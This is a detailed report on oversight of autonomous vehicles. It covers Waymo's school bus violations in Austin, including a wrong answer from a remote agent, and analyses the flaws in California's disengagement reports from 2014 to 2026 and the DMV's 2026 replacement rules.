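According to Markey's report, all seven companies claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that its system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions and can reject other advice "if it deems it appropriate". Zoox went further in its letter, writing that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

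A system can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as Waymo's did in the video with the cyclist. In Austin, the agent instead answered the car's query about whether the bus's signals were active. To catch the error, the system would have needed to reliably detect the signals' status itself.

Waymo (2024) says that its system does not rely solely on an agent's input. The protection this gives depends on the system's confidence before it sends the question. Suppose that agents answer 1 in 100 such questions wrongly, and that the system estimates a 50% chance of an active school bus. In 1,000 such stops, 500 involve an active bus, and agents wrongly answer "No" at five of them. They correctly answer "No" at 495 of the other 500. Five of the 500 "No" answers, or 1%, would therefore send a car past an active bus.

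The table repeats the calculation for a more confident system, and for two agents who make mistakes independently.

| Chance of an active bus before the question | After one "No" | After two "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 8% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

If the system is 50% sure that a school bus is active before it asks for help, it has little reason to doubt a usually reliable agent who answers "No". If it is 99% sure, the car should stay where it is after a single "No", because the bus is still as likely to be active as not. The Austin system could have been at either level, since some of Waymo's requests are only precautions. Waymo has not disclosed how sure the system was or how sure it must be to overrule an agent.

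A second opinion would help less than the table suggests if both agents saw the same unclear video, because they could make the same mistake. The car could also wait. It makes sense to demand more evidence for "No" than for "Yes", because wrongly passing the bus could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily usually delays traffic for a minute or so. But the car cannot wait indefinitely, because a bus parked with its signals off might not move all morning.

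The system could still have braked for a child it detected in its path, but the law also protects children whom a driver cannot yet see. In a separate case on 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Shepardson reported that, according to Waymo, the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The collision shows why an apparently clear path past a large vehicle may not be safe.

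### A different fault from the one Waymo recalled

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after one of them drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Because Waymo's fleet was then covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably already happened.

By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

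Waymo traced the problem to software it released on 20 August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. It wrongly determined that some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus were blocking the bus, so they moved off to clear the road. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault.

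The district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo installed the fix gradually, so some of the cars involved may not yet have had it, but that cannot explain the incidents in January.

On 12 January, the car stopped, sent a question to a remote agent and drove off after the agent answered wrongly. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that its software had classified it as blocking the bus. The recall fix may therefore have worked as intended that morning without preventing the violation. A bystander could not distinguish this failure from the one the recall addressed, because in both the car stops for a bus and then leaves too soon. The school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January, and the public does not know how many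 involved an agent.

The NTSB is aware of another incident, on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. It also added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). The agency does not appear to have published a final report by early December. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

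On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall fix was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. It is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

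Incidents could have become less frequent after the fix even if most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while roughly 35 school weeks passed between the fix and the new inquiry. If 12 incidents had happened before the fix and 18 after it, 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. That would still be a poor result for a repair that Waymo had described as complete. NHTSA also plans to determine what caused the later incidents, which could show whether agents' answers contributed to other incidents.

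Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation normally requires a camera or a witness.

### Waymo's defence and Koopman's criticism

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that he was also confident that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The events of 12 January slightly support this, since five human drivers passed the same bus and the Waymo had at least stopped first, but one incident cannot establish how often Waymo's cars or human drivers pass school buses.

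By contrast, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than people at obeying school bus laws. The useful comparison would be illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses, but the recall report contains no such comparison.

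Koopman also argues that a person with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is not quite fair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. A better measure is how well each responds to correction. According to Koopman, only 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend, while Waymo's cars kept passing buses after what he counts as two failed fixes.

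The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf, in the 24 November email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo would comply. Waymo refused. Koopman suggests it could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. A pause at school times would probably have kept the car off East Oltorf Street at 7:55 that morning. The car was empty, so the pause would not have interrupted a ride, though the car may have been on its way to a passenger.

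Before the NTSB released its findings, Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He wrote that a remote agent had done this in an earlier Waymo mishap. Waymo had described the information agents provide as "just one additional input", and Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many.

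By the usual definitions, however, the agent's answer in the Austin case was remote assistance, much like SAE's example of the empty bag. Koopman also suggests that a car could count as Level 2, which requires constant human supervision, while an agent is helping it. That fits the Austin case poorly, because Waymo's agents do not supervise the driving and cannot brake. His argument that regulators should judge the safety of the car and agent together is much stronger, because on 12 January the software correctly stopped the car but the combined system still broke the law.

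### What the public would have known without a camera

Austin's school buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing their extended stop arms. Koopman says this is the main reason most of the reports come from Austin. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, but reports there depend on somebody seeing the car. Without a camera or a witness on East Oltorf Street, the usual records would have contained very little about the incident.

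| Record | What it would have contained |
|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Nothing, because there was no crash |
| Traffic citations | Nothing, unless a police officer saw the car |
| Recall reports | Nothing, unless Waymo traced the incident to a defect |
| California's data on long stops | Nothing, because the car was in Texas |
| Waymo's own logs | The question and the answer, but Waymo keeps these private |

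The camera could show only that the car stopped and then drove on. The public learned of the agent's answer, "No," because the NTSB investigated and published it on 3 March.

Waymo wrote to Markey on 17 February, five weeks after the event in Austin, and withheld details of any such incidents as trade secrets. NTSB rules also restrict what a company involved in an investigation may disclose about it, but Waymo did not cite those rules as its reason.

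Waymo can detect such events without a bus camera. It found the first known case of the recalled fault through its own monitoring. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. No one issued a citation, and the public learned of the case from the recall report eleven weeks later.

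## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

California regulates automated cars more closely than Texas does. Its best-known records are the disengagement reports that companies testing these cars have had to file every year since 2014. These would also have omitted the Austin school bus incident, because the car on East Oltorf Street never left autonomous mode. For a decade, journalists and campaigners used the reports to rank developers, while the developers complained that the numbers were misleading. In 2026, the state adopted other measures to replace the reports.

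### What companies had to file

The California Code of Regulations defines a disengagement in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. With a safety driver aboard, it is a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology detects its own failure or when safe operation requires the driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For a driverless test car, it is a deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

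Every company with a permit to test on public roads had to file disengagement reports, whether or not its cars carried safety drivers. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), companies did not have to report driving under a deployment permit, which allows a company to serve the public. They could also leave out driving in simulation, on private roads, in other states or with systems below Level 3.

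Each reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, and reports were due on 1 January. A new permit holder's first report covered the time up to November of the following year, so a company that received its permit in January 2023 did not have to file until 1 January 2025. The DMV moved to suspend the permit of Pegasus Technology Holdings for failing to file a report for 2023, according to The Robot Report.

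The California DMV's form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, has one row for each disengagement. The company enters the date, the vehicle's identification number, the type of road and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement. It must also describe the cause in language that a non-technical reader can follow. The company also lists how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

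### One entry and one rate

Waymo's (2016) report for the year to November 2016 includes a typical early entry. In March 2016, a car on a street disengaged through "failure detection", meaning that the system found a fault in itself and sounded an alert. The stated cause was "a software discrepancy", and the driver took control after 1.7 seconds. At an assumed 25 mph, the car travelled about 62 feet in that time. Waymo's average takeover time was 0.9 seconds, or 33 feet at the same speed.

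The entry does not show what the software got wrong, whether anyone was near the car, or what would have happened without a driver. Waymo gave the same cause for 51 of its 124 disengagements that year. Another 30 were for an "unwanted maneuver", 20 for perception errors and 10 for reckless behaviour by other road users.

Waymo had 124 disengagements in 635,868 autonomous miles in California that year, or one every 5,128 miles (0.20 per 1,000 miles). In the previous period, which was two months longer, it had 341 in 424,331 miles, or 0.80 per 1,000.

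Nearly all of this fourfold improvement came from disengagements in which the system detected a failure, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Disengagements in which the driver had to take over for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo said most of the detected failures were faults such as a broken wire between the main and backup computers, or odd readings from a position sensor. The cars' hardware had become much more reliable, but there was far less evidence that the cars handled traffic better.

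### The figures for 2025 and earlier years

The latest release covers December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that has long criticised the industry, gives the figures for three of the main companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
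|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, so about half of the state's total came from other companies or from testing that the group did not count. Waymo and Zoox both drove more miles per disengagement than in 2024. Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646.

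A company's figure can change a lot in two years. In 2017, Zoox had 14 disengagements in 2,244 miles, or one every 160 miles, according to Claims Journal (2018). By 2019, it averaged about 1,700 miles per disengagement. Waymo has the longest record.

| Year to November | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 13,219 |
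| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

Waymo's miles per disengagement were about a third lower in 2025 than in 2020, although the company had gone from testing in California to running a large driverless taxi service there. The drop is more likely to reflect a change in what the test cars were doing than a decline in Waymo's readiness for passengers. Driving on familiar streets had probably moved into the taxi service, leaving the test cars to drive in newer places and with newer software.

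### Companies decided what counted

Waymo's cars switched in and out of autonomous mode "many thousands" of times in a year, according to its 2016 report, but the company judged that only 124 of these events met the legal definition of a disengagement. The rest included takeovers for a smoother ride. If there were 5,000 events in all, a number chosen for illustration, counting every one would have cut Waymo's average from 5,128 miles per disengagement to 127.

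The DMV originally intended to leave out routine events. Waymo's report quotes the department's explanation that the definition would keep manufacturers from "reporting each common or routine disengagement". But in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its replacement rules, the DMV described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions" and complained of overreporting. The text of the regulation supports the narrower reading, but companies could easily have applied the rule in both ways, since the DMV itself described it in both ways.

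Mercedes-Benz may have counted many more kinds of events as disengagements than Waymo did. In 2017 Mercedes-Benz reported 824 disengagements in about 1,088 miles, or one every 1.3 miles. Its cars were probably also less capable than Waymo's, but the totals do not show how much each factor contributed to the gap.

Waymo judged which takeovers mattered by replaying each one in a simulator to predict what the car and everyone around it would have done if the driver had not intervened. This is more informative than a driver's impression, but the prediction depends on Waymo's own model of how other people behave, and an outsider could not repeat the test.

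According to Consumer Watchdog, the DMV made eight companies, including Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, clarify vague entries in their 2017 reports. This helped readers understand the events that companies had listed, but it could not reveal any that a company had decided to leave out.

### Easy roads and cautious drivers

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that to get a good score he would "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do the real testing elsewhere.

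Suppose a company's cars disengage once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 miles on freeways. If they drive 10,000 city miles, they have ten disengagements, or 1,000 miles per disengagement. If the company adds 90,000 freeway miles, it should expect 4.5 more disengagements, and its average rises to about 6,900 miles per disengagement even though the cars have not improved.

The reports can't be used to calculate separate disengagement rates for streets and freeways, because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but gave miles only by car and month. This makes even similar averages hard to compare. In 2019 Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburbs and on freeways, so Cruise's slightly lower average could have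 been the more impressive one.

A company's score also depends on its safety drivers. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, said in Detroit News' *Cruise Posted Most California AV Testing Miles in 2020* (2021) that some companies have more conservative procedures for taking over than others. A low score may only mean that the driver was less willing to wait to see whether the car would recover. Vogt compared the impulse to take over to wanting to grab the wheel from the back seat, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

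Suppose a car meets ten alarming situations in 100,000 miles and would handle nine of them correctly. A cautious driver who takes over in all ten records 10,000 miles per disengagement. A driver who waits until the last moment takes over once and records 100,000, which is ten times better, but runs a much greater risk of a crash.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may also come to trust a car over time and intervene less, even if nobody has improved it. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of Aurora and a former head of Google's self-driving team, warned that measuring companies by their disengagement rate would make test drivers feel pressure about when to use the system. This is the most serious of the objections because it means the reports could have made testing more dangerous as well as harder to interpret.

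In principle, the legal definition protects cautious drivers because it excludes takeovers that safety did not require. Brad Templeton, a writer on automated cars, separates precautionary takeovers from true safety interventions in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*. But the company decides afterwards which kind each takeover was, which lets it choose what to report. Counting every takeover would remove this discretion but penalise caution.

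### Paid service and remote help

Once a company moved its cars from testing to deployment, the reports no longer included their disengagements. According to Hubbard, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the summer of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. It therefore drove roughly 17 million miles between July and September 2025, about five times the test mileage it reported for the entire year.

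The exemption also makes the state's mileage totals a poor guide to how much automated driving takes place. Test mileage fell from more than 9 million in 2023 to 4,498,066 in 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Part of the fall reflected less driving by Cruise, which drove 63% of the 3.3 million driverless test miles in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2024) and stopped after the October crash. But the total would also fall if a company turned a test into a paid service, even if it kept just as many cars on the road.

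California legislators tried to close this gap with *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session. From July 2025, it would have required reports of disengagements, collisions and traffic violations in deployment as well as testing. It did not become law.

Tesla is missing from the reports for another reason. Its Bay Area service uses human drivers with driver-assistance software, according to CBT News, and the reports cover only higher levels of automation. Abuelsamid complained in 2021 that Tesla was testing software with its customers while reporting no test miles.

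The reports also omit nearly all remote assistance, because the system normally keeps driving while an agent helps. A company can list a "remote operator" on the form as the person who started a disengagement, but only if autonomous mode ended.

Remote sessions are far more frequent than disengagements. Cruise averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020, but its cars opened a remote session every four to five miles in 2023. At those rates, a car would open about 6,300 remote sessions for every disengagement. This ratio is only a rough guide because the figures come from different years and different kinds of driving.

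In the summer of 2026, Waymo's cars made 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles. That was about 90 times the disengagement rate of its test cars in the year to November 2025, which was 0.05 per 1,000 miles. Disengagement reports do not count a car waiting safely for advice, so the difference does not mean that Waymo hid dangerous failures. However, it would be badly wrong to read the disengagement rate as "19,234 miles without human help".

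In its memo *AV Incident Reporting Email Address* (2023), the DMV told companies to email the department whenever a car reached a minimal risk condition and called a remote operator. It also asked about stopped cars that needed a roadside team. These notices were separate from the annual disengagement reports.

### How much 20 disengagements can show

Zoox's figure of 60,682 miles is based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. It varies by chance even if the cars and roads stay the same, typically by the square root of the expected number, which is about 4.5 for 20 disengagements.

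A 95% confidence interval gives the range of expected counts that are reasonably compatible with the 20 that Zoox observed. The exact Poisson interval runs from 12.2 to 30.9. Dividing Zoox's mileage by each end gives:

1,213,646 ÷ 30.9 ≈ 39,000 miles per disengagement

1,213,646 ÷ 12.2 ≈ 99,000 miles per disengagement

Thus, Zoox's underlying average could plausibly have been anywhere from 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Chance could easily raise the number of disengagements from 20 to 30 over the same mileage, even though the change would look like a serious decline in performance. The true range is probably wider, because disengagements are not independent when one software fault causes several of them.

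Waymo had 174 events, so its interval is narrower, from about 16,600 to 22,400 miles. It does not overlap with Zoox's, so chance is unlikely to explain Zoox's higher score. The calculation accounts only for random variation, so easier roads, less cautious drivers or a stricter definition of disengagement could still explain the difference.

The top companies' scores were often too close to rank reliably. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, listed Waymo first for 2020 with 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520. Waymo had 21 disengagements and Cruise had 27, and two more at Waymo would have reversed the order. Waymo's apparent decline between 2020 and 2025 is also uncertain, since a difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed.

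A very short test without disengagements provides almost no evidence that a car is reliable. In 2019 Tesla reported one autonomous trip of 12 miles around Palo Alto, with no disengagements. By the same method, that result is compatible with a car that disengages every four miles on average.

An average can also be mistaken for a limit. Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements, and Consumer Watchdog wrote in a headline that it "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If disengagements occurred at random, about a third of the stretches between them would have been longer than 700 miles. The drop from Nuro's earlier average of 2,044 miles is a better reason for concern, because its 244 disengagements in 2025 are far too many to be explained by chance, though they may reflect harder tests rather than worse software.

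### The companies' objections and the case for the reports

Waymo supported the measure before criticizing it. In February 2019, after its rate had halved, Waymo (2019) wrote that "a lower rate of disengagements shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. It added that disengagements in new territory were good because they revealed problems to solve. A year later, Waymo said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities or distinguish it from its rivals.

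Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, made the fullest case against disengagement reports in January 2020. He called them "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and said it was a "myth" that they gave a meaningful signal of commercial readiness. He argued that on sufficiently complex streets, even a well-trained driver would find it nearly impossible not to touch the wheel. According to GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder and CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time for New* (2020), he wanted companies to compare their cars with human drivers in the same environment and show a statistically significant difference.

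Cruise's attitude soon softened. In February 2021 its head of government affairs, Robert Grant, wrote that the company was proud of its latest report, which showed less than half the previous year's disengagement rate and no disengagements in the last three months. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in automated vehicles, had already said that some of the industry's objections were valid but others came across as "disingenuous". The changes of tone are a good reason to distrust how companies presented their scores, but they do not weaken Vogt's argument about city driving, which would be just as strong coming from a company with no scores to defend.

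The DMV largely agreed with the companies that the reports should not be used to compare them. Its spokesman said in 2020 that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another", and its 2026 release repeats the warning. The dispute was mainly over how others used the numbers. But once the state published miles and disengagements together, readers were bound to divide one by the other.

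The best defence of the reports was that nothing comparable existed. Consumer Watchdog's *Don’t Let Robot Cars Go Out Of Control On California Roads* called them the "only public window" on the technology. Abuelsamid considered the data largely meaningless, but he also called disengagements "the only publicly available metric we have". Arizona and Florida had attracted test fleets partly because they required no such disclosure.

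The alternatives companies proposed would have made the public more dependent on the companies. Vogt suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video, and Urmson wanted regulators to talk regularly with developers. Regulators could learn more from either than from a table of disengagements, but neither would give outsiders a figure to check. Vogt's proposed comparison with human drivers would have been much better evidence of safety, but Cruise intended to supply it only once its cars were ready for deployment, and the public also had an interest in the years of testing before that.

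The reports could still support some comparisons between companies. In 2020 Waymo had 0.033 disengagements per 1,000 miles, while the Toyota Research Institute had 422.6, almost 13,000 times as many. Different counting rules might account for a factor of 40, as in the example of Waymo reporting 124 of 5,000 events, and different roads and drivers could add to that. It is hard to see how these differences could explain the entire gap, so readers could safely conclude that Toyota's test cars needed a driver far more often than Waymo's. The reports could not show whether Waymo's or Cruise's cars needed a driver more often.

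### What researchers found in the data

Researchers have used the reports mainly to study why cars disengage and whether they do so less often with experience. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) covers the most disengagements, about 39,000, nearly all from 2019 to 2022. Test drivers started 77% of them, and 82% happened on streets. The reports do not break down miles by road type, so the 82% figure does not mean that streets are more difficult than freeways.

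The study's yearly totals imply that the statewide rate fell from 6.4 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2019 to 1.6 in 2022. The drop may reflect better cars, but the rate also depends on which companies were testing. Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz produced 61% of the disengagements in the study. If one of them had stopped testing, the statewide rate would have fallen without any improvement in the remaining cars.

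The study also sorted disengagements by cause and used contingency tables to test for associations. Its largest category, with 39% of the events, is "operator takeover", which describes who acted rather than what went wrong. Its mileage figures for individual companies are also unreliable. It lists about 11,000 miles for Cruise over the period, but Cruise drove 770,049 miles in 2020 alone.

Disengagements are hard to sort by cause because the DMV never supplied a standard list of causes. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used AI language models to classify the descriptions in the 2022 and 2023 reports. The most common problems included wrong predictions of other road users' behavior, inaccurate object detection and faulty motion planning. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*,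 had used language-processing software to extract causes and effects from the reports for 2014 to 2020.

Such software can process thousands of entries consistently, but it cannot recover what a company left out. No classifier could determine from the words "software discrepancy" what went wrong in the Waymo car in March 2016. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes more generally that finding the underlying causes would require access to the companies' own logs.

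*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews several earlier studies that looked for correlations. Banerjee and colleagues and Favarò and colleagues, both in 2018, found that cumulative disengagements rose with cumulative miles, which is almost certain to happen because neither total can fall. Dixit and colleagues found in 2016 that months with many automatic disengagements also had many manual ones. The review treats this as a sign of how far drivers trusted the cars, but a simpler explanation is that both numbers rise in months when the cars drive more.

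*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) contrasts an early analysis, which linked more autonomous miles to more accidents, with a later survey in which automatic disengagements became less common as companies gained experience. These findings are compatible, because a growing fleet can have more accidents in total while each car needs less help per mile. The survey also found that manual disengagements remained frequent. The paper attributes this to a lack of trust, but the same pattern would have appeared if companies had kept moving their tests to harder streets.

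*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) avoids some of these problems by treating disengagements as repeated failures of individual vehicles. It combines the events with each vehicle's monthly mileage from December 2017 to November 2019, so it can track changes that an annual average would hide. Waymo and Cruise each drove more than a million miles in that period, with around 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The method makes better use of the state's data, but it still depends on each company's decision about what counted as a disengagement.

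## The rules that replace disengagement reports

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations for automated vehicles and dropped disengagement reports. According to the DMV, the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The replacement reports also cover paid driverless services, which the old ones left out, but they still omit almost all remote assistance. A company has to report when its remote agents can't get a car moving, but not when they succeed.

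### What companies report

The California DMV sets the requirements for test cars in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and for cars in public service in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A company cannot charge for rides under a testing permit, so a robotaxi business needs a deployment permit.

| Report | Test cars | Paid driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly, if a safety driver takes over | Nothing to report, because nobody is in the driver's seat |
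| Immobilizations | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Only in the permit application |
| Miles travelled | Monthly, for each car | Quarterly, for each car |
| Crashes | On the federal deadlines | On the federal deadlines |

**System failures** are the closest replacement for disengagements. A company reports each time a safety driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. It gives the time, the place and a cause from a standard list, which the old reports lacked. It must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. Under the old rules, Waymo used such simulations to decide which takeovers counted.

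Companies still have to judge what counts as a malfunction, so two companies with identical cars could report different totals. Of Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016, the 51 "software discrepancies" would clearly qualify. The 30 "unwanted maneuvers" are harder to classify, because software can choose a bad maneuver while working as designed. The standard list of causes includes the weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests a broad definition. But the California DMV wrote that it wanted to exclude precautionary and routine takeovers, and that stakeholders had advocated the new measure for this reason.

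Immobilizations matter most for remote assistance. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue driving itself, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. There is no minimum duration. The company reports how long the car stood before a person drove it, whether remote assistance had tried to move it, and how it left the lane. It also reports whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks, or was within 50 metres of another of the company's immobilized cars.

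These reports will show how often agents tried and failed to free a car, but not their success rate, because the reports omit successes. They also give companies a poor incentive. A company whose roadside crew drives a stuck car away after five minutes must report an immobilization, while a company that leaves its car in the lane for 20 minutes until an agent finds a way around the obstacle probably doesn't have to.

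**Hard braking** means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph), at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The company reports what the system identified as the reason for braking, and "no recognized object" is one of the options. These reports could reveal cars that brake for no reason and risk being hit from behind, but they have little to do with remote assistance.

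**Miles travelled** let readers calculate a paid service's immobilizations per mile. Companies do not have to break down the miles by type of road, so driving on easy roads will make a fleet's rate look better, as it did in the old reports.

### When the reports start and who can see them

The monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the regulations took effect. Counting from 28 April, that was 26 August, so the first reports would be due in September. Paid services file quarterly, on the last day of March, June, September and December. Their first report covers July to September 2026, the first full quarter after the effective date. It is unclear whether that report was due on 30 September, the day the quarter ended, or on 31 December.

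Neither article gives a due date for the last disengagement reports, but those for the year to November 2025, due on 1 January 2026, are probably the last full set. Companies no longer have to file disengagement reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing. If that requirement ended on 28 April, no routine report covers safety drivers' takeovers for almost nine months, from 1 December 2025 to late August 2026.

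The articles do not require the DMV to publish the new reports, though it could do so every year, as it did with the disengagement reports. Companies must supply a redacted version of the data they submit, mark what they consider confidential and justify each redaction. The public may be able to obtain the redacted version under the state's public records law. A company that considers the location or cause of its immobilizations a trade secret can ask to withhold that information.

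### Requirements for remote staff

The new rules set separate requirements for agents, called "remote assistants" in the rules, and for remote drivers. The DMV revised its definitions to closely follow SAE's after the industry complained that those in the draft did not match.

| Requirement | Agents | Remote drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid driver's licence | Yes | Yes, held for at least three years |
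| Individual permit from the DMV | No | Yes |
| Limits on past violations and crashes | No | Yes |
| Training and certification for each type of task | Yes | Yes |
| Company assessment of fatigue | No | Yes |

The omission in the last row is surprising because an agent working through the night can misread a school bus's signals as easily as a tired remote driver can misjudge a gap. In both cases, the car may act on the mistake.

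Agents and remote drivers must both be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. They must also be able to immobilize it or make it move when an emergency official asks. Because agents must be able to make a car move, Waymo's tool for moving a car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph probably counts as assistance in California. Tesla's method is clearly remote driving, so its staff would need individual permits to use it with driverless cars in the state.

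Overseas agents qualify under the rules, which require a valid licence but not an American one. The DMV confirmed to the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign licences. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore continue to help cars in San Francisco, despite Senator Markey's objections to overseas staffing.

A company must describe how it assigns requests and how it determines the number of agents it needs at a given time, but no provision sets a minimum number of agents or a maximum number of vehicles per agent. No provision requires a count of requests or sessions either, so the DMV might not be able to tell whether a company's staffing plan works.

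The DMV gets some of the other information that companies withheld from Markey. To obtain a permit for driverless cars, a company must describe its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles are acceptably safe. The description must cover response times, what prompts a car to request help, and both the average and the maximum latency. Waymo gave Markey only medians. Companies submit the description when they apply for a permit or change one, not every month, so the response times may be badly out of date if a fleet has since doubled in size. Companies can also redact the public version.

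The DMV can now also respond to inadequate staffing by ordering a smaller fleet in a particular area, shorter hours, or a person in each car. Previously its only formal penalties were to suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. Halving a fleet while keeping the same agents doubles the number of agents per car, so by ordering a cut the DMV can in effect impose a staffing ratio on one company without a general rule.

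### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to certify that they answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated phone line and through a voice device on the car. These requirements implement AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and someone on the remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

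This is the nearest thing in the rules to a staffing standard. Suppose 12 calls an hour come in at random and each takes five minutes on average, so that one person is busy on average. The standard call-centre formula gives these results:

| People on the line | Calls that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

Four people are needed to answer more than 98% of the calls in time, although they spend three-quarters of their shift waiting. The rule requires enough staff "to ensure" an answer within 30 seconds, but doesn't set a percentage of calls that must meet that limit. No company can strictly guarantee a 30-second answer if calls arrive in bursts.

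A quick answer also does not guarantee that the car will move soon. If a firefighter reaches someone after 20 seconds but the car needs a roadside crew, it may block the street for another half hour. The rule might not have prevented the obstructions that dispatchers were calling about during the San Francisco blackout.

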